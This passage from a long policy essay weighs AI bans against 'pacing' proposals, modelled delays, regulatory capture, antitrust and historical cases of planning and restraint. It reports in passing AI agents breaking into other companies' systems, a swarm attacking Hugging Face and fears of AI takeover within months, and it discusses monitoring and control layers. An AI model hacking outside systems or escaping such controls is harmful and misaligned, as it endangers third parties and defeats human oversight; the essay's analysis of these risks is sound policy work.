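- The most dangerous systems would need extensive safety guarantees before anyone developed or deployed them, and weaker ones would face lighter oversight.

The proposal relies mainly on its caps on computing power. Aguirre considers them practical because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips, so governments can enforce the caps through the supply chain. But a fixed cap would permit increasingly capable systems as training methods improved. Legislators would have to keep lowering it, and inspectors would eventually face the same problem as those of a central project. A ban that lasted for decades would probably also have to restrict research into training methods,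 which are much easier to hide than data centres.

Aguirre responds to concerns about delay by proposing what he calls Tool AI. Companies could keep building very capable systems as long as they didn't combine all three properties, and he expects such tools to transform medicine and science. If he is right, a ban would lead to far fewer deaths than Bostrom's figures suggest, since Bostrom assumes that only superintelligence can prevent most deaths. A ban would still sacrifice some benefits, because autonomy is a large part of what makes AI useful in research, and today's agents already have a good deal of it.

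Aguirre doesn't rule out building something more powerful one day. He wants humanity as a whole to make that choice, once the science and institutions are ready.

### What the employees asked for

The call to slow AI development came from inside the industry, after a few alarming months. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) lists the main events. In April Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Mythos model had found security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. In June the company called for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause and disclosed that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of its internal code. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into other companies' systems.

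A week later, employees of the frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 of them have now signed. The signatories included senior executives, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

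The signatories wrote that the world may need the option to buy time but lacks the tools to do so, though they didn't yet ask anyone to slow down. They also wrote that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. The leader in the race model faces the same pressure, wanting to be careful but risking the lead by doing so. One signatory commented that pacing works only if it is international, and that a bad implementation could make things worse.

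OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, it said that AI might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. By September, Amodei thought the world had reached that point.

### Three steps and five principles

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that pacing doesn't mean halting training or technical progress. Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could take over the whole internet, and he thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

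1. Every frontier developer would let outside evaluators work inside the company. They would check whether it kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess how it trained its models as well as the finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
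3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

The steps didn't have to come strictly in order, and a single company could provide only the evaluators on its own. In November Amodei turned the plan into five principles for legislation. Lifland (2026) quotes them at length in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress.

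| Principle | What companies would have to do | Who would check |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess the risks whenever they start to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and disclose serious incidents | The company first, then the outsiders in the next two rows |
| Testing and auditing | Put frontier models through rigorous tests | Government agencies, or third parties they license |
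| Embedded evaluators | Give outsiders roughly the access an employee has | The evaluators |
| Speed limit | Wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve future ones | A qualified agency, which could lengthen the wait |
| Pacing the frontier | Hold back models that reach certain capability thresholds until safety and security have improved to match | The government, which could block training, internal use or release |

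The newest idea is a speed limit, a compulsory wait that would give people two or three months to study each much stronger model before it helped to make the next. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear power station. He points out that recursive self-improvement comes in degrees. AI companies have used models for years to write routine code, without controversy. At the other extreme, a model would build its successor, which would build its own, without any person intervening or understanding the process.

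It would be hard to check that a developer was observing the wait, because the model would still be on its own computers and its staff would have good reason to try it out. Evaluators with access to the company's logs could see who was using the model, but they would also have to judge for what purpose. Anthropic's version of the rule forbids only research that aims to improve capabilities, and a technique that makes a model more reliable can serve both safety and capabilities.

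The fifth principle requires even more judgement, because an official would have to decide whether safety had improved enough to approve a model. Lifland accepts that governments need the power to block models, since the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's interests against their own. But he would rather cap the computing power that a company may use for AI research and development, which an inspector can check by counting chips, without having to decide what is safe.

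Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies agree not to train models below a certain perplexity until they can understand and monitor AI much better. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so a lower score means a better model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think this would be good but less good than other limits, partly because developers could game it. For example, a company could build a very capable model that never used the letter Z, which would predict ordinary text badly and so stay within the limit. Pachocki concedes that the limit wouldn't account for progress made after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training.

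### What governments and companies have done

By December 2026 the US government had adopted a voluntary version of some of this. On September 29 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using President Trump's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that it recommends for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

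1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it is aligned, and keep it from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

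The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, so a company that ignored it would face no new penalty. Trump called the accord morally binding. Its four layers deal with how carefully a company works. They do not limit how fast it advances or require it to wait before using a new model to help build the next. The text says only that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

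Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. On the same day, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The board committee is supposed to prevent that, but it can do so only if the directors are willing to overrule the company's executives.

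Anthropic has gone further with evaluators. Amodei says the company has begun working with embedded evaluators since his September essay. METR's eleven-week review has already shown how much outsiders can learn that way, but they still need Anthropic's permission to get in.

The third step has barely begun. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in late September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold talks on the technology's risks and benefits, with a round due in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are closely matched, though the American one calls the subject "SI". The channel resembles the hotlines that nuclear powers use to prevent misunderstandings. If a swarm of American agents attacked a Chinese hospital,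 somebody in Washington could use it to explain that nobody had ordered the attack. The channel would be well worth having, but neither government has agreed to slow its development of AI.

Anthropic's most concrete step towards slowing down was to put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the decision. He calls the delay very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he could extend it if he isn't satisfied with progress by January.

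### Why six weeks becomes three days

The AI Futures Project added the delay to its model of AI progress and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is only slightly higher.

The estimate is so small because Anthropic's staff kept looking for better methods, with help from the models they already had. A training run that starts in January can use everything they learned after November, so it should produce a better model than the November run would have. The researchers mainly lose the help that the new model would have given them in the meantime, and their current models can do much of the same work.

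If this is right, Anthropic may lose six weeks of sales of its next model because of the delay, but only a few days of its research lead. Investors don't seem to have minded. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* that the company's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news.

However, the forecast measures only time, and Amodei delayed the run mainly for other reasons. Six weeks of security work could prevent the theft of the model, which would matter even if the delay barely changed the timeline. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post adds that Anthropic has also moved a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. That should slow the research itself, which postponing one training run barely affects.

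Waiting periods slow development more, because they apply to every new model. Alongside his legislative proposal, Amodei committed Anthropic to a 14-day wait as an experiment. Lifland estimated how much later AI would fully automate AI research, and then nearly all white-collar work, under each rule. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

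| Wait before a new model helps to build the next | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

For the figures on the longer wait, Lifland generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers even small improvements to a model. All the figures are uncertain because they depend on one group's view of how AI speeds up research.

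A wait has a limited effect for much the same reason as the postponed training run. Researchers carry on with the best model they are allowed to use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. If superintelligence were six generations of models away and all research stopped for 60 days after each generation, superintelligence would arrive 360 days late. Gould and Bostock estimate a delay about a third as long.

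Amodei wanted an extra year or two, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals wouldn't provide it. The qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially, and Lifland recommends that it do so. Otherwise, most of the extra time would have to come from the government blocking models, and nobody can say how often it would do that.

### Whose interests the rules would serve

Axios reported in December that Sacks had dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. The suspicion is reasonable. If audits and evaluators cost every developer $50 million a year, a company worth a trillion dollars can easily afford it, but a start-up may never open. A rule that slows every company can also preserve their current ranking, and Anthropic is at or near the top.

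Some features of the plan count against the charge. The wait applies to models significantly more capable than earlier ones, so it would hold back the leader more than a company that was catching up. A legislature can also exempt small firms. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) discusses a California bill that would impose a similar wait and a cap on research computing, but only on developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier research.

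An industry that wanted to capture its regulator would probably ask for a weak federal law that overrode stricter state laws and protected companies from lawsuits. Amodei opposes both. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he says that federal law should mostly be a floor and that states should be free to go further. He also says that a company that complies with the law should still be liable when its carelessness does harm, though this is a weaker standard than Aguirre's strict liability.

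The accord that Sacks praised is more vulnerable to capture by industry than the plan he attacked, because it lets companies meet to write their own standards and gives no official the power to enforce them.

Evaluators are the weakest point. A developer that can choose and dismiss its own evaluators will tend to prefer lenient ones. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes an earlier Anthropic framework meant to prevent this. Under that framework, evaluators could have no financial ties to the developer, and a system of ratings and assignments would stop companies from shopping around. A law without something similar would deserve much of Sacks's suspicion.

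Karpf worries about the same conflict of interest but draws the opposite conclusion from Sacks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he argues that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest can't be aligned, and points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares. He thinks the proposals look roughly like good ideas but don't work in detail. For example, METR can't penalise anyone, whereas banks take their supervisors seriously because the government can impose severe penalties on them.

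Karpf's criticism applies fully to the accord, the 14-day experiment and the postponed training run, all of which the companies can abandon at any time. It applies much less to the November principles, which Amodei published two months after Karpf wrote. They would let a government block models and would make access for evaluators compulsory. Karpf can fairly reply that the principles are only a proposal, and that Anthropic can set its own pace until Congress passes a law.

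### Competitors and the law that keeps them apart

AI companies can't simply agree among themselves to slow down, because antitrust law forbids competitors, with good reason, to make deals that restrict what they offer. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because German carmakers had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust any better than the law required, even though they had the technology to do so. A court could see an agreement among AI companies to hold back better models as very similar, and such an agreement could also keep prices up.

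Amodei acknowledges that some of the most useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. A statute would avoid most of this problem, because if the law makes every company wait 60 days, the companies don't have to agree with one another, and an agency, rather than the companies, sets the length of the wait. Congress could also exempt agreements that an agency had approved, but that would come close to the monopoly Hayek described.

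American law doesn't bind Chinese laboratories, though, and many people consider this a decisive objection to a legal slowdown. If the United States slows down and China doesn't, the first superintelligence may belong to an authoritarian state. Amodei shares that fear and gives it as a reason for rejecting a pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable".

By his own estimate, the leading American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, which suggests how much the United States could slow down without losing its lead. A 60-day wait, which Gould and Bostock expect to cause about four months of delay in all, would use up at least a third of that lead but not all of it. The extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September would exhaust it, so to get that time the United States would also have to slow China down or persuade it to slow itself.

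Amodei wants to do some of each. He supports three bills to tighten controls on exports of chips and chipmaking technology, and he praised the hotline. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Export controls may make it harder to get a rival to cooperate, however, since a government that believes its rival is using safety as an excuse to stay ahead has little reason to stop. Any agreement would also depend on each side being able to verify what the other was doing.

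### Too slow to matter

Supporters of a ban think pacing is far too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog, somewhere near the edge of the Grand Canyon. After the September essay, he wrote that Amodei wanted to slow down to 50, but that the only sensible thing was to stop the car. After seeing the 14-day wait, he revised the 50 to 85.

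Lifland would also pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would let development resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, has called for a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that Christiano thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months.

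These people disagree with Amodei mainly about how long it will take to make AI safe. He thinks a year or two of extra work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk, and that with the right choices people can make it very small. Lifland thinks that would take many years, even if AI helps with the research. If Amodei is right, a strict form of pacing might be enough, and a ban would waste time while people are dying. If Lifland is right, a delay of a few months would achieve little. America's lead is much shorter than the delay he thinks necessary, so only an agreement with China would provide the rest of the time.

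Nobody has good evidence about this number, and the people who study alignment most closely disagree about it. That is a reason to prefer rules that a government can tighten. An agency could extend the 60-day wait to 200 days if the first few waits turned up problems that nobody could fix, and Lifland values even the 14-day version partly as practice. The inspectors, the chip counts and the power to block models would also help enforce a ban. But tightening takes time, and if Christiano is right about the next year, a government that starts with a mild rule may never get to the strict one.

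### Planning or buying time

Under pacing, the law governs when to build superintelligence, which is one of the four decisions involved in planning a singularity. Pacing also affects the decision about aims if developers must show that a model is aligned before they can go ahead with it. It leaves the choice of builder almost entirely to the market.

The signers of the employees' letter wanted the option of more time, and Amodei adds that society must have a say in how people use AI and needs time to deliberate. On this view, pacing gives other people the chance to plan for the singularity.

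Pacing AI development favors building superintelligence by default. Companies carry on unless an official finds a reason to stop them, so if the public never reaches a decision, they will eventually build it. Under a ban, nobody builds it unless scientists and the public agree. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, but that leaves the decision to a company with strong commercial reasons to continue.

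Pacing also has to last long enough for somebody else to decide. Four months might be enough for researchers to study a new model closely, but few legislatures could hold hearings, pass a law and set up an agency to enforce it in that time.

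## Whether anyone can steer it

Pacing, bans and central projects all assume that people can change how superintelligence arrives, but some thinkers reject this. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can foresee future knowledge, which would leave planners with little to work from. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that people find out what a technology does only after it has become hard to change. The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the whole economy, argue that competition has already fixed the course.

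### Planning what nobody knows yet

Popper claimed in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that he had proved by logic alone that nobody can predict the course of history. *Can we predict the future course of history?* outlines the proof:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences history.
2. Nobody can predict by rational or scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
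3. Therefore nobody can predict the course of history.

Popper's argument depends mainly on its second step. Anyone who could fully describe next year's discovery today would already have made it. He was attacking Marxists, who thought economic laws guaranteed the end of capitalism, but his argument also seems to count against planning a singularity, because a superintelligence depends on discoveries that nobody has made.

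Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the second step is true only by definition. Popper counts as future knowledge only what nobody knows now, so it follows that nobody knows it now. Similarly, telling students that they can't answer the questions they can't answer doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. The article accepts that the future will bring many surprises, but treats this as a good guess from experience, not a proof. It also mentions a milder reply, that people can foresee an invention in outline. Some people predicted television early in the twentieth century without knowing how to build a set. Good's 1965 account of machines that design better machines was a similar prediction.

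A planner also needs less foresight than a prophet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that Popper distinguished conditional predictions ("if X happens, Y will happen") from unconditional prophecies that Y will happen. Astronomers can prophesy eclipses because the solar system, unlike human society, is isolated and repetitive. But a government considering a limit on computer chips only needs to compare conditional predictions of what would probably happen with the limit and without it.

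Popper's distinction between laws and trends is more of a problem for people who are confident about when a singularity will happen. A trend can reverse when the conditions behind it change, and both Kurzweil's smooth curves and the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic are trends.

Popper opposed remaking a whole society to a blueprint, because human actions have consequences that nobody can foresee. He supported piecemeal social engineering, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* treats separately from utopian social engineering. It consists of limited reforms that people can criticise and undo. A 60-day wait that an agency can lengthen or drop is a fairly good example of such a reform, while Goertzel's AI Nanny is close to the opposite. But launching a superintelligence isn't piecemeal either, even if a private company does it.

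### Too early to know, too late to change

Collingridge set out his dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody yet knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. Genus and Stirling quote the rest in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

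*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that a technology's effects become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and build it into social and economic life, which also makes it hard to remove. In 1900 a city could easily have kept cars out of its centre, but nobody had seen a traffic jam. By 1960 traffic jams were familiar, but shops, houses and jobs were already in places that people could reach only by car.

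Collingridge still saw some hope of control, and he wanted decisions to be corrigible, meaning easy to correct once someone finds a mistake. Genus and Stirling list his other methods, including keeping several technical options open, choosing technologies that still work when people make errors, and managing how far society comes to depend on any one technology. He preferred systems of many small units to a few huge ones that need specialised and expensive infrastructure. Frontier AI has moved towards huge systems of this kind, and a company that has spent $100 billion on data centres will fight hard against a rule that leaves them idle.

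In late 2026 AI is in a better position than the dilemma suggests, because governments have learned a good deal about what can go wrong from METR's review and the attack on Hugging Face, and nobody has yet built a superintelligence. This may not last. If AI keeps speeding up its own development, the clearest evidence of danger might arrive only months before the danger does. Controlling a superintelligence with the wrong aims could also be impossible once it exists, not just expensive and slow. Governments should therefore act on weaker evidence than they would need for a technology they could fix later.

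### The claim that the course is fixed

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream that will reach the valley floor even if people put barriers in its way. They conclude that someone will build agents that replace human workers entirely, because such agents will be far more useful than tools that only assist people.

Their evidence is that inventions tend to appear soon after they become possible. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. By the essay's estimate, the computing power needed for GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained the model in 2022. Isolated societies also converge. When Cortés reached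 Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had irrigation, street grids, taxes and a standing army, much as the Spanish did.

The three authors founded Mechanize, and their essay ends with an advertisement for software engineers. The Algorithmic Bridge's *New AI Startup Wants to Take Your Job ‘as Fast as Possible’* quotes Besiroglu telling The New York Times that the company wants a fully automated economy "as fast as possible". People who sell automation have an obvious interest in convincing others that somebody else would build it anyway.

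Simultaneous invention does show that stopping one inventor achieves little, but nobody was trying to stop Hall or Héroult, so it doesn't show what happens when every possible inventor faces the same restriction. An invention also doesn't determine who will control it and answer for it. Britain put nearly all its telephones under the Post Office in 1912, while a private company came to dominate in the United States.

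Barnett and colleagues argue that efforts to prevent a technology fail if it offers quick and overwhelming economic or military gains. They think nuclear power was easy to restrict because people could burn coal or gas instead. They consider nuclear weapons a better test because nothing else does the same job, and many countries built them despite efforts to limit their spread. They also cite Britain's failure to stop its industrial machinery from being copied abroad, and American controls on strong encryption, which collapsed within five years in the 1990s. They accept that human cloning looks like a counterexample, but say it would take decades or centuries to give any country an advantage.

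The nuclear case supports Barnett and colleagues less than they suggest. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but nine have them today. Treaties, inspections, alliances and threats had a large effect on who got the bomb, though they didn't rid the world of it. Barnett and colleagues also concede that delay and regulation may be possible, so even on their account people could influence when superintelligence arrives, who builds it and what aims it has.

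Luke Drago, who runs another AI start-up, also rejects total determinism in *Technocalvinism*, arguing that people can still choose which technologies to speed up. *Water Above the Ocean* accepts a good deal of determinism, and says that the way a society produces things largely predicts what the society is like. It criticizes the Mechanize essay for spending barely a paragraph and a half on why the automated world would be good, and for giving no evidence.

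Popper rejected Marxism because it treated a trend as a law, and he would have rejected Mechanize's essay for the same reason. Marx thought politics could at most ease the transition to a future that was coming anyway, and Mechanize wants to speed up the arrival of a future it also considers inevitable. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) find that prominent disputes about AI's future are largely philosophical disagreements about how technology changes, and that the material facts play a smaller part than the participants suppose.

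### When competition leaves no choice

In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a more careful version of determinism, in which military and economic competition can force societies onto one path. A state that refuses a useful weapon risks conquest, and a company that refuses a cheaper process risks bankruptcy, so the survivors are eventually those that adopted the new technology, whatever anyone wanted. Dafoe also thought determinists and their critics could both be right at different scales. Someone who studies one laboratory for five years will see people arguing and choosing, but over five centuries and the whole world, mostly the winners of that competition are visible.

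On this account, competitors lose the choice of whether to adopt a technology if abstaining hurts them before they can change their minds, and if nobody can restrain them all together. In Japan, these conditions held, lapsed and then returned. Its warlords adopted guns quickly while fighting one another in the sixteenth century. After the Tokugawa shoguns unified the country, they kept gunmaking small and under licence for more than two hundred years. Then American warships arrived in 1853, and Japan rearmed within a generation.

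*Technological Change and the International System* supports part of this mechanism, arguing that stronger competition between states makes leaders more willing to adopt policies that speed up new technology. If so, the pressure varies with the level of rivalry, and governments would have more choice about AI if they reduced their rivalry and less if they described AI as a race.

So if Dafoe is right, a country probably can't steer alone for long, but all the leading competitors might still be able to steer together. The period when superintelligence arrives may also be too short for competition to eliminate everyone who hesitates. A six-month delay won't destroy the United States, though a start-up might lose its investors.

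### The quarrel over planned science

British scientists argued about steering research long before AI became a widespread concern. The physicist J. D. Bernal, a Marxist, argued in *The Social Function of Science* (1939) that Britain spent far too little on research and wasted much of it through poor organisation. He wanted the state to pay for much more science and direct it towards human needs, and he pointed to the Soviet Union as a model.

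In *The Republic of Science*, the chemist and philosopher Polanyi (1962) called this aim "impossible and indeed nonsensical". He asked readers to imagine several people assembling a giant jigsaw puzzle as fast as possible. If each takes a share of the pieces away to work alone, hardly any will fit together. If one person directs everybody else, the group can do no better than that person. They do best by working in sight of one another, so each can respond whenever somebody fits a piece. Polanyi thought science works in the same way, with published results playing the role of prices in Hayek's market.

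Polanyi also recalled that in January 1945 he and the philosopher Bertrand Russell were asked on a BBC radio programme what practical uses Einstein's theory of relativity might have, and neither could think of any. The first atomic bomb exploded a few months later. Polanyi argued that nobody could have planned the theory's discovery for the sake of this use, since two well-informed people couldn't foresee it even forty years after the theory appeared.

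The Royal Society tried to coordinate British research after the war. It asked committees to list neglected subjects and eventually recommended seven new schools of research, including one for analytical chemistry. Polanyi held the chair of physical chemistry at Manchester, but nobody there ever told him about the recommendation.

Michael Polanyi concluded that "you can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it", but his argument leaves more room for steering than this suggests. He granted that a society might come to abhor some branch of science and stop it, as the Soviet Union had stopped genetics for twenty-five years, and that scientists might willingly turn to public tasks in an emergency. He also excluded from his argument the work of industrial and government laboratories, where people now build frontier AI.

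Polanyi's jigsaw also depends on everyone seeing the pieces, but frontier developers now keep many of their most important methods secret from one another. Hartl (2012), in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, takes Polanyi's warnings about economic influence on science seriously but argues for a more moderate form of his main conclusions. The history since 1962 also suggests a more moderate view. Governments now fund research on a scale closer to what Bernal hoped for, but they usually let other scientists judge which proposals deserve the money, as Polanyi wanted.

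### Plans to build something

The atomic bomb, which Polanyi failed to foresee, came from one of the most centralised research projects in history. The table compares that project with three other large plans.

| Plan | Cost or scale | What planners knew at the start | How they could check success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–1945 | About $2 billion, and some 125,000 workers at its peak | Fission releases energy, and a bomb looked feasible on paper | A test explosion | A working bomb in July 1945 |
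| Apollo, 1961–1972 | About $25 billion, and some 400,000 workers at its peak | The physics of the journey, and that people could survive in space | A landing and a safe return | A Moon landing in July 1969 |
| Japan's Fifth Generation project, 1982–1992 | About ¥54 billion, or more than $400 million | How to make computers draw logical inferences in narrow fields | No agreed test of an intelligent computer | Working machines that hardly anyone wanted |
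| Glushkov's Soviet network, 1962–1970 | A planned 20,000 local terminals and up to 200 regional centres | How to connect computers, but not how to plan an economy with them | Honest figures from ministries | The leadership refused to pay for the full network |

Neither American project had all the knowledge it needed. In 1944 the scientists at Los Alamos found that their simplest design for a plutonium bomb wouldn't work, because plutonium from their reactors would set itself off too early. They reorganised the laboratory around a different design. The project had also been funding several methods of producing bomb material in parallel, because nobody knew which would succeed. Popper was right that the planners couldn't foresee these discoveries, but they could describe the problem exactly and fund many attempts to solve it.

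Apollo had a similar advantage. When Kennedy set the goal in May 1961, the United States had about fifteen minutes' experience of sending people into space. Engineers hadn't settled how to reach the Moon, but they could work out how much thrust each route needed. Congress also paid for the result without expecting customers to buy it.

Japan's trade ministry organised the Fifth Generation project, which had to please customers. Before anyone knew which approach would work, its planners committed to special computers that would run many logical inferences at once, and hoped that these would lead to machines that understood language. The engineers built the computers, but ordinary chips meanwhile improved so quickly that cheap general-purpose machines could do most of the same work. Later progress in AI came mainly from training on data.

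Glushkov's network failed for more political reasons. It would have let Moscow see directly what factories and ministries were doing, and many of them had good reason to keep their figures vague. A plan needs the cooperation of the people it exposes, and Glushkov could offer them little in return. The finance ministry and the statistical agency also fought over who would control the network.

An AI Manhattan Project would face both sorts of problem. Developers know a good deal about how to make models more capable, and a government could pay for more chips and experiments. But nobody knows how to make a superintelligence share its makers' aims, or what test would prove that it did. More money could therefore speed up an intelligence explosion without making it safe.

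### Attempts to hold back

Stopping a technology requires less invention than building one, but more people have to cooperate.

| Case | Scale | What people knew beforehand | Whether anyone could check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar, 1974–1975 | About 140 scientists at the conference | Some gene-splicing experiments might be dangerous | Partly, through research grants | The pause held until scientists agreed rules |
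| Human reproductive cloning, from 1997 | Bans in dozens of countries | Most cloned animals died early or before birth | Hardly, since a small clinic could try it | No confirmed birth |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 198 parties, and a fund of more than $4 billion | Certain gases destroy ozone, and a hole had opened over Antarctica | Yes, from trade records and air samples | A phase-out of about 99% of the listed chemicals |
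| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | More than 180 parties | Germ weapons could kill huge numbers of people | No, since it has no inspectors | The Soviet Union broke it on a vast scale |

Biologists dealt with Collingridge's dilemma quite well at the Asilomar conference in California. In 1974, a group had asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments, such as those that might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. The conference replaced the pause with safety rules that were stricter for experiments with greater possible danger. The US National Institutes of Health made its own version a condition of funding in 1976, then relaxed it as no evidence of harm appeared. These early controls were based on little evidence, but they delayed most of the work by months. However, the scientists were few, shared a funder and hadn't yet raised billions from investors. Even with these advantages,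 researchers in San Francisco used an uncertified piece of DNA in 1977 while racing to clone the insulin gene.

Human cloning has been easier to resist because hardly anybody gains from it. Scientists made 277 attempts to produce Dolly the sheep, born in 1996, and no parent has much reason to accept those odds. Editing the genes of embryos offers parents more, and restraint failed in 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had produced the first gene-edited babies. A court sent him to prison. His experiment did no harm beyond the families involved, but a single breach of a ban on superintelligence might be enough to defeat the ban.

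The Montreal Protocol restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. A few chemical companies made most of them, and the largest, DuPont, came to support limits as substitutes became practical. Member countries also restricted trade in the gases with countries that stayed out, and richer members paid poorer ones to switch. In 2018 scientists noticed that the atmosphere contained more of one banned gas than official figures could explain. They traced much of the excess to eastern China, and emissions then fell before a few years of cheating had done serious damage to the ozone layer.

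Nobody had a comparable way to detect germ weapons. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in supposedly civilian research institutes. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed bad meat, and Moscow admitted the truth only in 1992. Negotiators spent years drafting an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001, partly because it doubted that inspectors would catch cheats.

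The same two rivals did much better at arms control when they could inspect each other. Under a 1987 treaty they destroyed 2,692 medium-range missiles, and each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. These weapons were useful, so the treaty is a partial exception to the Mechanize rule. The treaty ended in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of building a forbidden missile.

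Across these cases, restraint was much easier when there were few actors, cheap substitutes and a reliable way to detect cheating. It also helped if the first violation was tolerable, because others then had time to respond. Knowing that something was dangerous wasn't enough, as the germ weapons show. AI lacks a good substitute, since Aguirre's Tool AI would give up some of the autonomy that customers want, and a first violation may be very hard to tolerate. The prospects for restraining AI therefore depend heavily on whether anyone can detect cheating early.

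### Chips, copies and cheaper training

Training a frontier model is hard to hide. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the specialised chips required, and for the finest patterns it uses machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells commercially. The chips go into buildings that draw as much electricity as a city, and a new power station can't be hidden for long. Large-scale germ production would be easier to conceal, since it could take place in a brewery.

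The more power AI computing uses, the harder it is to hide. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), training the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts, which an office block could hide. A one-gigawatt data centre uses 24 million kilowatt-hours a day, nearly 6,700 times as much, and infrared cameras can detect heat from such sites even if their owners don't declare them.

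The finished model is much harder to control than its training. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, so unlike a missile, it can be copied onto a portable drive. A thief who got the weights would still need chips to run the model, but far fewer than it took to train it. Once a developer publishes the weights, nobody can recall them.

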